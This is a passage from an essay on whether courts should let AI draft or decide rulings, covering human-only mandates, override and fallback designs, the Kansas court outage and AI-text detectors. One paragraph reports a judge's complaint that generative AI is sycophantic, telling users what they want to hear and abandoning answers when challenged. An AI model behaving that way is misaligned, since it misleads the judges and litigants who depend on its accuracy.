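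Even if the legal argument succeeds, it gives only limited support to a human-only mandate. Farooqui defines the right as one to have final decisions "made or superintended" by human judges, and a judge who approves AI-first rulings arguably superintends them. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents European lawyers, went further in 2021. It said, in a passage Farooqui quotes, that judges should not be allowed to delegate "all or part" of their decision-making power to an AI tool. That rule would probably exclude AI-first rulings, but it would still allow a judge to search a database with AI, because doing so delegates no power to decide.

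Satterthwaite wants judges themselves to choose whether to use AI and which tools to use, so she does not ask for a ban either. She cites Brazil, where more than 80 million cases await judgment and many people think a tool that speeds up adjudication is worth the risks. Her word "access" might seem to permit Vos's scheme, in which a human judge is involved only on appeal, but her comments on small claims suggest she would reject it.

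Satterthwaite's discussion of lawyers supports the same conclusion. She fears that governments will replace legal aid with cheaper AI programs, and many professionals would share her concern. Zhang and Xu report an international survey of more than 1,200 professionals, 83% of whom considered it inappropriate for AI to give legal advice. But Satterthwaite also welcomes AI as a help to legal aid lawyers, and cites a field study in which 90% of those with free access to it reported getting more done. In her view, a lawyer who uses AI is still a human lawyer. It is hard to see why the same would not be true of a judge who uses it for similar work.

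### Writing the reasons

The argument from writing goes further, because having a human make the final decision does not answer it. A judge who tries to explain a result in writing sometimes finds that she can't. One UK judge said that a critical part of writing "the clever bit" of a judgment is thinking the result through in a human way. Most of the Supreme Court justices in the focus groups said they write their own judgments. A judicial assistant might supply research or a chronology, but one justice described going back to the cases and original documents before relying on either.

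If AI writes the analysis, the judge loses this test of her decision. The parties and the appeal court may also receive reasons that had little to do with why she ruled as she did. Satterthwaite reports a related concern from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, that a judge who starts with an AI system's answer may end up justifying her departure from it instead of explaining her decision.

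The three American judges described earlier, who decide first and ask AI for a draft afterwards, protect themselves against anchoring but lose much of the benefit of writing, since they settle the result before anyone tries to set out the reasons. They might still notice a gap in the reasoning when they edit the draft. But a language model can write fluent reasons for whichever side the judge picks, so a weak decision may look strong.

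This is a good argument against having AI draft the analysis, but perhaps not against having it draft the rest of a judgment. One UK judge complained that three-quarters of a typical English judgment consists of facts, statutes and the parties' arguments, and would happily let AI write that part and leave the judge to add the decision. This makes more sense on appeal, where another court has already found the facts. A judge who mostly handles county court cases called finding the facts the main part of the job and put it "very much on the human side of the boundary". If the judge in the deposit dispute wrote the facts herself, she would have to state where the landlord sent the list and why he sent it there, which would probably lead her to look for page 14.

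### Reading a draft first

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney who warned about tentative rulings, told the Los Angeles Times that AI could save judges time on motions for summary judgment, which often repeat the same case law and paragraphs. But he called using AI to generate rulings "problematic" because a draft may predispose the judge before she has done any legal analysis.

Some judges think a machine's suggestions will become harder to resist as the tools improve. In a speech also from the Judiciary of England and Wales (2024), Vos relayed a warning from Marc Clément, a judge at the administrative tribunal in Lyon, France. Clément said courts and officials can easily get around laws against automated decisions by having the machine do the calculations and "advise" a human what to decide. He expected economic pressure to stop people from questioning the advice.

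Satterthwaite thinks the problem begins with uses of AI well short of drafting a full judgment, such as summaries that play down part of the evidence and tools that change a judgment's legal meaning while rewriting it for clarity. She is sceptical of the usual remedy, having the judge check the output, because a judge who checks it properly has to repeat the work and saves little or no time. She also reports the UN Secretary-General's concern that judges may face reprisals for departing from a system's recommendation.

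The argument most directly supports requiring the judge to form her own view before she consults AI. This would prevent AI-first rulings but still allow most other assistance. Such a rule is difficult to enforce, because nobody outside the judge's chambers knows what she read first. A court can much more easily decline to buy software that writes tentative rulings, which is a practical reason for a wider ban than the argument strictly needs. However, the narrower rule would be easier to check if software recorded when a judge opened a draft, or if she kept a dated note of her first view, much as Quebec's checklist suggests.

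### The law-clerk reply

Judges have long relied on other people's drafts. Rob Oftring, the Los Angeles court's spokesman, defended the pilot by saying that research attorneys and law clerks already summarise, research and draft, and that the judge still decides independently. *The right to a human judge*, a commentary from the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, raises the possibility that a language model is just another form of this help. It notes that judges in England and Wales don't generally have to describe the research behind a judgment, whether a person or a machine did it.

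The firm answers that AI makes a different kind of mistake. Its fabrications look like real law, so they get past a judge's usual checks. Clerks misread cases but very rarely invent them. The difference is real but limited, because a judge can catch an invented case by looking it up.

A judge can also question a clerk. If she asks why the chronology leaves out a text message, the clerk can say whether he missed it or thought it irrelevant, which helps her decide how far to trust the rest. AI gives less useful answers, according to objections by Bell that Vos listed in an August 2026 lecture, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*. Bell complains that generative AI answers confidently, then changes or withdraws the answer just as calmly when challenged. Bell also objects to its sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A judge who pushes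 back may therefore get agreement instead of the information she needs.

Clerks are also learning the job. One of the UK judges said that courts have judicial assistants partly to give them an opportunity, and others in the room agreed. Bell similarly complains that the phrase "a human in the loop" suggests one person alone with a machine rather than a profession whose members teach each other.

The difference in scale may matter most. A clerk with an odd view of landlords affects one judge's cases for a year or two, but a model with the same view, used across a state, affects every deposit dispute there, and the judges on appeal may be using it too. UK judges valued having several judges on hard appeals because they bring different points of view, and one presumed that a panel of AI judges would be pointless.

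But these differences don't support every argument for human-only rulings. Hochman made his remark about judicial assistants and law clerks, who he says greatly influence a judge when they propose a result first. If he is right, courts should worry about clerks' tentative rulings too. The argument from writing also applies to any judge who signs an opinion that someone else wrote. The UK Supreme Court's practice of having justices write their own judgments is consistent with both arguments. A human-only mandate would still allow a busy judge to skim and sign a clerk's draft, so an American court that let clerks draft opinions while banning AI drafts would have to defend the ban on other grounds, such as fabrication or scale.

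### Who supplies the model

Judicial independence usually means that governments and litigants cannot put pressure on a judge. Satterthwaite extends the concern to the companies that build AI. Under the UN's basic principles on the judiciary, judges must decide without improper influence, direct or indirect, from any quarter. Only a few companies can supply advanced models, and a court that relies on one company may find it hard to switch. If the company claims trade secrets, judges may not be able to find out how it trained the model or how often the model makes errors. Bell (2025), in *Remarks on the launch of M Zou, C Poncibò, Martin Ebers*, also objects to this secrecy and adds that even the designers cannot see how these models reach their outputs.

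Satterthwaite also worries that a tool with a built-in bias toward the most common solution could gradually change a country's law without any judge or legislature choosing to change it. Governments can exploit AI's influence on judges too. She reports that courts in China use AI to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges a reason to follow the model's output.

AI tools can also create a more ordinary conflict of interest. Learned Hand runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which can end up in court. Bell mentions a group of class actions in New York in which authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. If the judge in such a case used a tool that ran on an OpenAI model to summarise the filings, she would be using the defendant's product. The plaintiffs could reasonably object even without evidence of tampering, because a judge must both be impartial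 and appear so.

Having a human make the final decision does not solve this problem, because the influence comes earlier. But short of a ban, a court could own its system, require independent testing, or stop using a supplier's model in cases where the supplier is a party. Satterthwaite herself recommends putting judges in charge of adoption and publishing key information about the systems. Responding to criticism of his court's restrictions on generative AI, even Bell said he was open to persuasion about closed systems that kept each case's data separate and had effective quality assurance, Lawyers Weekly reported. Private publishers have also supplied judges with case law for generations, although a judge who distrusts a publisher's summary can read the full case.

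### Conscience

The rules sometimes seem to lead to a result that a decent judge would not want to reach. One UK judge said that when logic produces an answer that looks wrong, something has gone badly wrong, and that judges get the job partly because they can notice this and find "a practical, humane result". Bell thinks generative AI lacks any ethical foundation. Satterthwaite argues that AI draws on patterns in precedent, while judges must at times depart from those patterns to do justice. Some common-law judges told her they feared the law would stagnate.

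In the deposit dispute, the landlord could argue that the statute only required him to send a list within 21 days, and he did send one, though to an address he knew the tenant had left. Many judges would refuse to let him benefit from that. They would probably find a legal basis for refusing, for example by reading "send her" a list as requiring him to use an address where she might receive it.

An AI system may well reach the same result, since many past rulings show judges refusing to reward bad faith. Solovey and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots, like people, waver between the letter and the spirit of the law in hard cases. Resting the argument on what machines cannot do is therefore risky. A stronger argument concerns who may depart from the apparent rule. A judge who does so risks her reputation on the claim that justice required it, and a higher court can rule that she was wrong.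 The Supreme Court of Pakistan similarly held, in a 2025 decision on judicial AI that Satterthwaite quotes, that a court's legitimacy comes from people's belief that a fellow human listened, understood and "acted with conscience".

The drawback is that the discretion that lets one judge act on conscience may let another act on prejudice. One of the UK judges thought that human involvement makes most minor sentencing worse because judges' personal preferences affect the sentence. Huq's scepticism about a right to a human decision draws on similar doubts about human decision-makers. Even if the value of conscience outweighs this risk, it only partly supports a human-only mandate. A judge who has used AI for research can still refuse an unjust result, as long as she has real authority to refuse and has seen the facts that ought to trouble her. If she relied on an AI summary that left out the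 text message, she would not have seen those facts.

### Dividing the work

These arguments apply most strongly to AI that reads the evidence or writes the analysis, and least to AI that does clerical work. A narrower proposal in recent legal scholarship builds on that difference. It would give some tasks entirely to software and leave others entirely to people, and avoid having a judge and a machine share a task.

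Software could handle communication with people who want to file a claim, transcribe hearings, retrieve documents by criteria the judge sets, put a finished ruling into the court's template and remove names before publication. Once a court had established that the software did one of these jobs properly, the judge would not need to supervise that job. The judge herself would still find the facts, apply the law and give reasons.

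The proposal rests on the view that people are bad at supervising machines. They tend to stop paying attention when the machine is usually right, and they find its mistakes hard to spot because machines don't err for the same reasons people do. A supervisor can even make matters worse, because a court may accept a tool that it would never have trusted to work alone. On this view, a human check gives the parties a false sense of safety, while openly handing a task to software would at least force the court to ask whether the software is good enough.

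When AI summarises evidence, answers legal questions about a particular case or drafts a ruling, it is hard to separate the machine's choices from the judge's. Under the proposal, lawmakers would decide openly whether a human or a machine should do each of these tasks, even if that means forbidding AI. In the tenant's case, software could transcribe the hearing and send out the order, while the judge reads the exhibits herself.

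Clerical work can affect people's rights too. Satterthwaite warns that a system that misclassifies a new case may delay it. She also describes a dispute over Poland's software for assigning cases to judges, which gave one judge 56 cases in a single draw while others got few or none. One of the UK judges tried using AI to transcribe a hearing but could not use the result. Much therefore depends on how carefully a court tests a tool before it stops checking the tool's output.

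Very large cases are a more serious difficulty. UK judges told Solovey and colleagues that some cases contain more material than any human can realistically take in, and that AI could at least pick out what is relevant. Under a clean division, the judge in such a case can either try to read everything herself or let the software choose what she sees and trust its choice.

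## The case for a human override and fallback

A court could use AI in every ruling and still insist that people be able to take over from it. The argument is that any AI system will sometimes give a wrong answer, stop working, or overlook what matters in a case, and a court can't stop deciding disputes when that happens. People must therefore be able to reject what the system produces and decide cases without it.

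The argument starts from the premise that AI systems sometimes fail, which is hard to deny. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which sets out the fallback idea in detail, says that however rigorously developers test a system, "there will always be situations for which the system fails". It also acknowledges that people make mistakes. The argument requires only that judges get some cases right that AI gets wrong and can work when AI can't, even if they are no more accurate than AI on average.

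The second step is that courts should keep working when their computers fail, because people depend on them. A tenant who is owed a deposit has no other court to go to, and a person seeking protection from a violent partner may not be able to wait. When hackers got into the Kansas courts' computers in 2023, the state's Supreme Court kept the courts open and told lawyers to file on paper.

The third step is the weakest, because the backup could be another machine, as in Kerala's order on transcription. A second AI product would get a court through many outages and cost much less than a reserve of judges. It would not help if an attack took down the court's network, or if both products had learned the same mistake from the same published cases. If the two products gave different answers, somebody would have to choose between them. So a court needs people who can take over, but they don't have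 to be the first backup for every failure.

### Three failures, three remedies

Suppose the software decides the deposit dispute for the landlord because he posted his list in time. A judge who spots the mistake needs the authority to reject that ruling and must feel able to use it. The Blueprint describes a hospital that wrongly denied a patient pain medication because its software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she found the explanation, her doctors were afraid to override the system. Judges are usually harder to dismiss than doctors, but the UN Secretary-General's worry about reprisals suggests that some would hesitate too.

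A judge's signature on a ruling does not prove that the judge had real authority over it. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) cites an advocate general's opinion to the EU's Court of Justice, under which a decision still counts as solely automated if the person involved cannot influence the link between the automated processing and the outcome. If a judge had to sign whatever the software produced, litigants would have no human override.

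Rejecting the ruling must also have practical consequences. The Blueprint asks organisations to enter the new decision throughout the system, undo the effects of the old one, and take steps to avoid repeating the error. If the landlord has already kept the $1,100, the court's file must be corrected and he must also pay the money back.

An outage is easy to notice, but it leaves no AI ruling for a judge to reject, so the authority to override rulings doesn't help. The court needs judges and clerks who can do the work themselves, and they need the case files, the statutes and blank forms. How well judges keep the ability to work this way is a separate question.

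The power to override helps only someone who already suspects a problem, so catching the cases that software misses requires a person who checks without being prompted. At a hearing, that person may be the judge, who can ask a tenant what happened. If there is no hearing, a court could have judges reread a random sample of files before seeing the software's summary.

Suppose a court issues 200 rulings a day and the software has missed something decisive in 2% of them, or four a day. A judge who rereads ten random files a day will find one of the four about once every five days, if she always recognises the error. Her checks leave most of the affected people without help, but they let the court estimate how often the software misses something decisive, which it can't do from complaints.

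### One mistake in many courts

A shared model changes how errors are distributed, even if it makes no more of them. If 100 judges read a new statute on notice independently, and each has a 5% chance of misreading it, about five will get it wrong. Losing parties can then cite the conflicting rulings on appeal.

If all 100 judges instead follow one model with the same 5% chance of misreading the statute, the average number of mistaken judges is still five, but one time in twenty every judge is wrong. When that happens, no judge in the state has ruled the other way, so the appeal court sees no conflicting rulings that would alert it to the mistake. It may also be using the same model.

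Real courts fall between these two extremes. Judges already copy each other's mistakes, and they won't all accept every model output. Learned Hand uses models from three companies, which might make a shared error less likely, although models trained on the same published law could easily repeat the same misreading.

A shared error is also easier to repair once somebody has found it. The supplier can fix it in one place, and a court that has recorded which version of the software it used can list the rulings to recheck. Mistakes by 100 separate judges have to be found one at a time. Finding the shared error early therefore matters most, which is a good reason to keep at least some judges, including some on appeal, who rule without the shared model.

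### Where the person stands

A court can place the human decision-maker at several points in the process, and no single point covers all three failures.

| Where the person stands | Wrong output | Outage | Missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | Covered if the approver notices | Covered only if approvers can decide from scratch | Covered only if the approver reads the file |
| Appeal after issue | Covered if a party complains in time | Not covered | Covered only if a party notices |
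| Opt-out at the start | Avoided by those who opt out | Partly covered, since some judges still work without AI | Avoided by those who opt out, unless the judge misses it too |
| Referral by the system | Covered where the system registers doubt | Not covered | Rarely covered |

#### Approval before issue

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, offers AI-first rulings with human approval. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes argued entirely on documents. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and issues as the award.

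The claimant files the case and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses and the parties' contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. If it agrees, the parties exchange written submissions. The software summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties check the summaries. The software also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster.

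According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, that arbitrator edits the software's summary of the key issues, comments on its analysis of them, and then receives a draft award. LawSites' *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reported that she can also see all the relevant evidence. She may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

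Letting the parties check the summaries is the best feature of this design. A tenant who saw that a summary had left out her text message could point that out before anyone had decided the case, and she would have good reason to check. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes the parties as the first level of human oversight. But the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. If the software mentioned the text message and then gave it no weight, only the arbitrator could catch the mistake. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* calls the arbitrator "ultimately responsible" for doing so.

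After the arbitrator signs the award, there is little chance to correct errors. The parties have ten business days to request corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator can't reconsider the merits. A court may not help either. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a claimant alleged that the arbitrator in an ordinary AAA case had outsourced his role to AI. The federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the arbitrator's alleged use of AI. Protection against errors therefore depends almost entirely on how often human reviewers catch them before signing.

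The AAA is better prepared for an outage than its rules suggest. The rules don't mention outages, but they let the AAA decide what to do in situations they don't cover and extend deadlines in exceptional circumstances. The AAA can also take a case off the platform if it doesn't fit, though this helps with an unusual dispute only if someone recognises that it is unusual. It also still has its ordinary arbitrators, who decide cases without this system every day.

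There is little evidence yet of how the approval step works in practice. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises decisions 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but it gave the same figures before the launch, based on "early testing". Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, so it is unknown how often arbitrators will rewrite the draft. The AAA still expected to expand the system later in the year, according to its *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026).

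#### Appeal after issue

Using human judges only for appeals saves the most judicial time. If parties appealed 5% of a court's 200 daily rulings, ten cases a day would reach a judge. Two judges who each heard six cases a day could handle them all.

The saving also leaves the court short of judges when it can't use the software. In an outage, those two judges could decide only 12 of the day's 200 new cases. The software might clear the rest within hours of coming back, so a short outage would mainly hurt people with urgent cases. But if the court had stopped trusting the software, it would have almost nobody to do its work.

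An appeal may also come too late to prevent harm. For systems that can cause immediate financial harm, such as by withholding wages, the Blueprint calls for human help immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. A tenant can recover a deposit months later with little harm from the delay, but a tenant evicted because of a faulty ruling may find someone else living in the flat.

#### Opt-out at the start

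An opt-out protects people who know their case is unusual or who can't use the system. The Blueprint cites a Colorado unemployment system that denied many people access to benefits because it required a smartphone and offered no readily available human alternative. If a court used a similar system, some people would be unable to bring their cases.

An opt-out also gives some judges regular practice at working without AI. Suppose that one litigant in ten opts out in the 200-case court. The 20 human-only cases need a little over three judges at six cases a day each, and the remaining 180 need 18 judges at ten a day each. The court therefore needs between one and two more judges than if everyone used the software.

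A human fallback works only if people use it. If the software rules tomorrow and the human judge rules in six months, few tenants will wait. The Blueprint says opting out should not be unreasonably burdensome and asks for published statistics on who chooses the human alternative. A court would also have to decide what happens if the landlord wants the software and the tenant wants a judge. The AAA requires both parties to consent to the software, so either can insist on the ordinary process.

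#### Referral by the system

Bhatt and Sargeant propose what they call algorithmic resignation, in which an organisation builds software that withholds its answer in some situations and leaves the decision to an unaided person. The software might do this when its prediction is very uncertain, or when a case differs from anything in its training data. The organisation chooses the confidence level below which nobody sees the output. They argue that showing people uncertain predictions would probably make their decisions worse. Warnings are a milder alternative to hiding the output.

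A threshold is useful only if the system's confidence matches its accuracy, a property researchers call calibration. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 95% confidence, about 95% of them are right. Suppose it gives 160 of the day's 200 rulings with that confidence and refers the other 40 to judges. The court should expect about eight wrong rulings among the 160, and it will need nearly seven judges for the 40. A higher threshold would reduce the errors but require more judges.

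Missed cases are a worse problem for this approach. If the software never took account of page 14, nothing on that page can lower its confidence. A court can partly compensate by referring whole categories of dispute regardless of the software's confidence, such as every case in which the parties disagree about where a notice went. Bhatt and Sargeant allow for general policies like this. Their article is a short proposal without an experiment, so it offers no evidence of how many errors referral would prevent in a court.

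### The Blueprint's afterlife

The fallback principle was one of five in the Blueprint, which was written by the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and was never binding. At its launch, Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) reported that officials expected enforcement to come from agencies, each in its own sector.

The Blueprint's ideas did reach binding policy for federal agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces them through a decade of advocacy into the Blueprint, and then directly into a memorandum by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies. That memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

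President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The White House immediately took the Blueprint off its website, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* judged that it was "likely no longer operative". However, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) announced an order to revise and reissue the OMB memorandum.

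The replacement keeps much of the principle. OMB still requires agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI and to have a plan for discontinuing a system that performs badly. The National Law Review lists human oversight, remedies or appeals for people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and a duty to pause systems that don't comply, but not a right to opt out at the start. Friedler and Selbst stress the two memoranda's shared origin, which suggests that a fallback has support beyond one party.

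Neither memorandum governs the courts, which are not executive agencies, though the current one presumably covers agency officials who decide immigration and benefits claims. American judges and litigants have no equivalent rule, so whether a court has a fallback depends mostly on its planning and budget.

### Kansas on paper

Early on 12 October 2023, affiliates of a Russian-based ransomware group broke into the Kansas state courts' computers, as Chief Justice Marla Luckert recounted for the state's lawyers (Luckert (2024), in *Judicial Branch Systems Returning From Cyberattack Stronger*). The attack forced a long statewide shutdown of electronic filing and case management. These systems handled records and filings rather than decisions.

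According to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Kansas district courts finish working through backlog*, district courts in 104 counties used paper from mid-October to early January. Lawyers delivered documents by hand, fax, mail or courier and paid by cash, check or money order. Some had never filed on paper, and the Judicial Branch's *Supreme Court says state courts will stay open* (2023) directed them, and anyone who needed a refresher, to instructions and forms. People seeking protection from abuse or stalking couldn't file their requests online until December.

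The recovery was slow too. By 19 December, courts in only 28 counties had their case management system back, and the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Judicial branch continues restoring case management* attributed delays in the rest to performance problems. At that point, the public search portal lacked filings from the outage and could also be missing recent payments, a spokesperson told StateScoop (*Kansas courts system reboots after October cyberattack*). Some clerks' offices shortened their hours so staff could enter the paper records. They finished in May 2024, with help from a shared team of about a dozen clerks. Luckert told legislators that a full recovery would cost $2.6 million, KSHB reported.

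The outage lasted about twelve weeks, and catching up took roughly four more months. Kansas judges could still hold hearings and rule because the software had never done that work. A court that lost its AI drafting tool would keep its records but produce fewer rulings, and an attack that cut off both the tool and the records would be worse.

Kansas's shared case management system left 104 counties exposed to a single attack. The exception was Johnson County, the only county whose district court still ran its own system. But the shared system later let clerks help with backlogs in other districts, which they could not do before Kansas introduced it.

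### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose a court has 20 judges and receives 200 cases every working day. With AI, each judge issues ten rulings a day, so the court keeps up. Without it, each judge issues six, and the court decides only 120 cases a day. An AI outage lasting 15 working days would therefore leave 1,200 cases undecided.

When the software returns, the court can again decide 200 cases a day, which is only enough for the new ones, so the backlog would never shrink. If overtime or visiting judges add 10% to its capacity, the court can decide 220 a day, including 20 from the backlog. The backlog would then take 60 working days, or about three months, to clear.

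The recovery time equals the length of the outage multiplied by the daily shortfall and divided by the daily spare capacity, here 15 × 80 ÷ 20 = 60 days. Each day of outage adds four days of recovery. With only 5% spare capacity, the court would need 120 days. If the judges were out of practice and managed five rulings a day instead of six, the backlog would reach 1,500 and take 75 days to clear.

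If the court took cases strictly in order, nobody would wait more than about six working days. Most litigants, such as those in a deposit dispute, could tolerate that delay. It might be dangerous for someone who needs a protection order, so during the outage the court has to choose which 120 of each day's 200 cases to hear first.

A hidden error can take longer to fix than an outage. Suppose the software runs without interruption for 15 days, during which the court issues 3,000 rulings, and the court then learns that the software has been misreading a statute. If each ruling took as much work to recheck as a new case, the court would need 150 days at the same spare capacity of 20 cases a day. It could finish in 15 days by rechecking only the 300 rulings that involved the statute, provided its records were good enough to identify them.

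### More than a legal right

A statute that gives everyone a human decision on request would not supply these judges, files or records, so a court has to arrange them in advance. Someone needs the authority to switch the software off for one type of case or for all of them, and a list of the cases to hear first when it is off. Copies of the files and the law must be kept where the same attack can't reach them. Clerks need paper forms and some practice with them, and judges need to do enough work without the software to stay capable of it. The court should record which tool and version helped to produce each ruling. Publishing average and maximum waiting times, as the Blueprint requests, would also help, because a human alternative can be officially available but too slow for anyone to use in time.

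Funding is probably the hardest part. At six rulings a day, the invented court would need 34 judges to keep up without AI, but a legislature that sees 20 doing the work will be tempted to pay for only 20. Keeping all 34 would cancel most of the software's savings. Two extra judges would be a more realistic reserve. They would permanently provide the 10% of spare capacity. They could also work during the outage, which would reduce the backlog from 1,200 cases to 1,020 and the recovery from 60 days to 51.

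## The case against a human-only mandate

A human-only mandate would automatically give a court its fallback, because judges would already be deciding every case without AI. Opponents doubt that legislators could define what the mandate forbids, that anyone could tell when a judge had broken it, and that courts could keep up without AI while litigants use it to file more. They usually propose letting judges use AI openly, under rules, rather than letting machines decide cases.

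### What counts as AI

A law that bans AI from rulings has to define AI, and much of the ordinary software judges use now contains it. Legal databases write answers as well as list cases. Transcription and translation programs use techniques related to those behind chatbots, and word processors can finish a sentence or rewrite a paragraph. One guide for people suing without a lawyer, quoted in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, recommends Microsoft Copilot because it is free and "comes with Windows computers", which many judges also have.

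Suppliers also change these products without asking the courts. If a publisher added AI to its search box, a judge who had been complying with the mandate could start breaking it without noticing.

The US federal courts have spent three years on a related drafting problem. Their Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been working on a proposed Rule 707, which would hold AI output that a party presents at trial without an expert witness to the same reliability standards as expert testimony. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI report in a malpractice case concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The rule would not cover the software that judges themselves use, but its drafters still had to distinguish AI from other software.

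Their first draft, published in August 2025, covered "machine-generated evidence" and exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence (WLF, 2026). The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that a mercury thermometer is not a machine and has little in common with a Google Maps result (AAJ, 2026). Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

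In May 2026 the committee switched to the term "artificial intelligence". Its new draft, printed in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), follows a 2020 statute and defines the term as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by humans, can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition covers chatbots, legal databases that rank cases by likely relevance, and arguably spelling checkers. The breadth does little harm in Rule 707, which applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A human-only mandate with the same definition would not have that limit.

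The committee put the redraft to outside experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. Panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The project also includes a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which are recordings or other items fabricated with AI. A separate committee has considered whether Civil Rule 11, on the signing of court papers, needs a certification about AI, and its agenda papers advised against one. Like the redraft, both proposals concern what parties and lawyers bring to court.

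The stalled rulemaking is only partial evidence against a mandate, because the difficulty of defining AI was one obstacle among several. The Justice Department argued that Rule 707 would serve little purpose, since existing rules already cover relevant evidence. The deepfake rule is on hold mainly because few judges have encountered deepfakes (only 15 of 931 in a survey). Quebec's judges avoided the definition problem by limiting their guidelines to generative AI and listing tasks. A mandate could do the same and forbid software to propose findings or write reasons, while still allowing spelling checkers. It would still have to specify whether search and summaries are allowed, and those cases are harder and more important.

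### What a detector can show

If a legislature settles on a definition, someone still has to check whether judges are complying. The obvious tool is an AI-text detector, which estimates from word choice and sentence patterns whether a language model wrote a passage. It can wrongly flag a person's writing (a false positive) or miss text that AI wrote. Users can reduce false positives by raising the threshold for flagging, but the detector then misses more AI text.

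The best detectors rarely flag human writing. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Southern California (USC), ran a leading one, Pangram, on a sample of US federal complaints. According to The Decoder, it flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023, when hardly anybody had a chatbot. At that rate, a court issuing 200 rulings a day, none of them written with AI, would still face about one false accusation every four working days. A single flagged document is also too few to estimate the rate precisely.

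Detectors more often err by missing AI text. In an analysis cited in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Jaeho Lee of the research group Epoch AI found that they sometimes miss AI text that imitates real authors. Judges who use Learned Hand can give the software samples of their own style, and text it produces from them would be roughly of this kind. Detectors are also less accurate in unusual genres. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical writing, the newest version of Pangram caught only 32% of AI-written proofs when it worked from text extracted from PDF files.

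Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that legal writing also gives AI detectors less evidence, because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard phrases. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California. To calibrate their estimates, the Stanford researchers compared filings with hallucinated citations, where AI use is practically certain, with a set of controls. They then estimated what share of recent complaints look more like the filings with hallucinated citations than like filings from before ChatGPT. This method produces an estimate for a county's filings as a whole.

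*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to study politicians who do not say when they use AI. The researchers took 1,400 written statements from the UK Parliament and 1,400 motions from Sweden's, all from before chatbots were publicly available. A language model summarised each text, and models then wrote a full version from the summary, as a politician might ask them to. The researchers trained a classifier on the human and AI versions, choosing a type whose reasons for a decision people can inspect, and measured false positives on texts from 2021 and most of 2022. When they applied it to texts published up to April 2026, they found a steady rise in undisclosed AI writing in both parliaments from 2022 onwards.

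Nobody knows who wrote the recent texts, so the researchers could not check individual results. Human readers could not reliably check them either, since people in the experiments the researchers cite recognised AI text about 50% to 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers warn that false accusations damage reputations and that short texts are easier to misclassify. For *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram on US and Chinese government documents, with some funding from its maker. They also advise against confident claims about single documents, and a disciplinary case against a judge would rest on such a claim.

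Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would catch only drafting. It would miss a judge who asked a chatbot which side should win and then wrote the ruling herself. In the Northwestern survey, federal judges used AI for research far more often than for drafting, so a detector would miss most of what a full mandate prohibits. It might also flag a judge who didn't use AI but quoted a brief that a litigant's chatbot had written.

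### Use out of sight

If breaches are this hard to detect, some judges will presumably keep using AI and stop admitting it. Under a ban, a judge with thirty cases to hear tomorrow might paste a tenant's exhibits into a personal chatbot account on her phone, and she could hardly ask a colleague whether the summary looked right. A court that permits AI can choose the product, keep the files confidential, log the queries, train the users and insist on checks.

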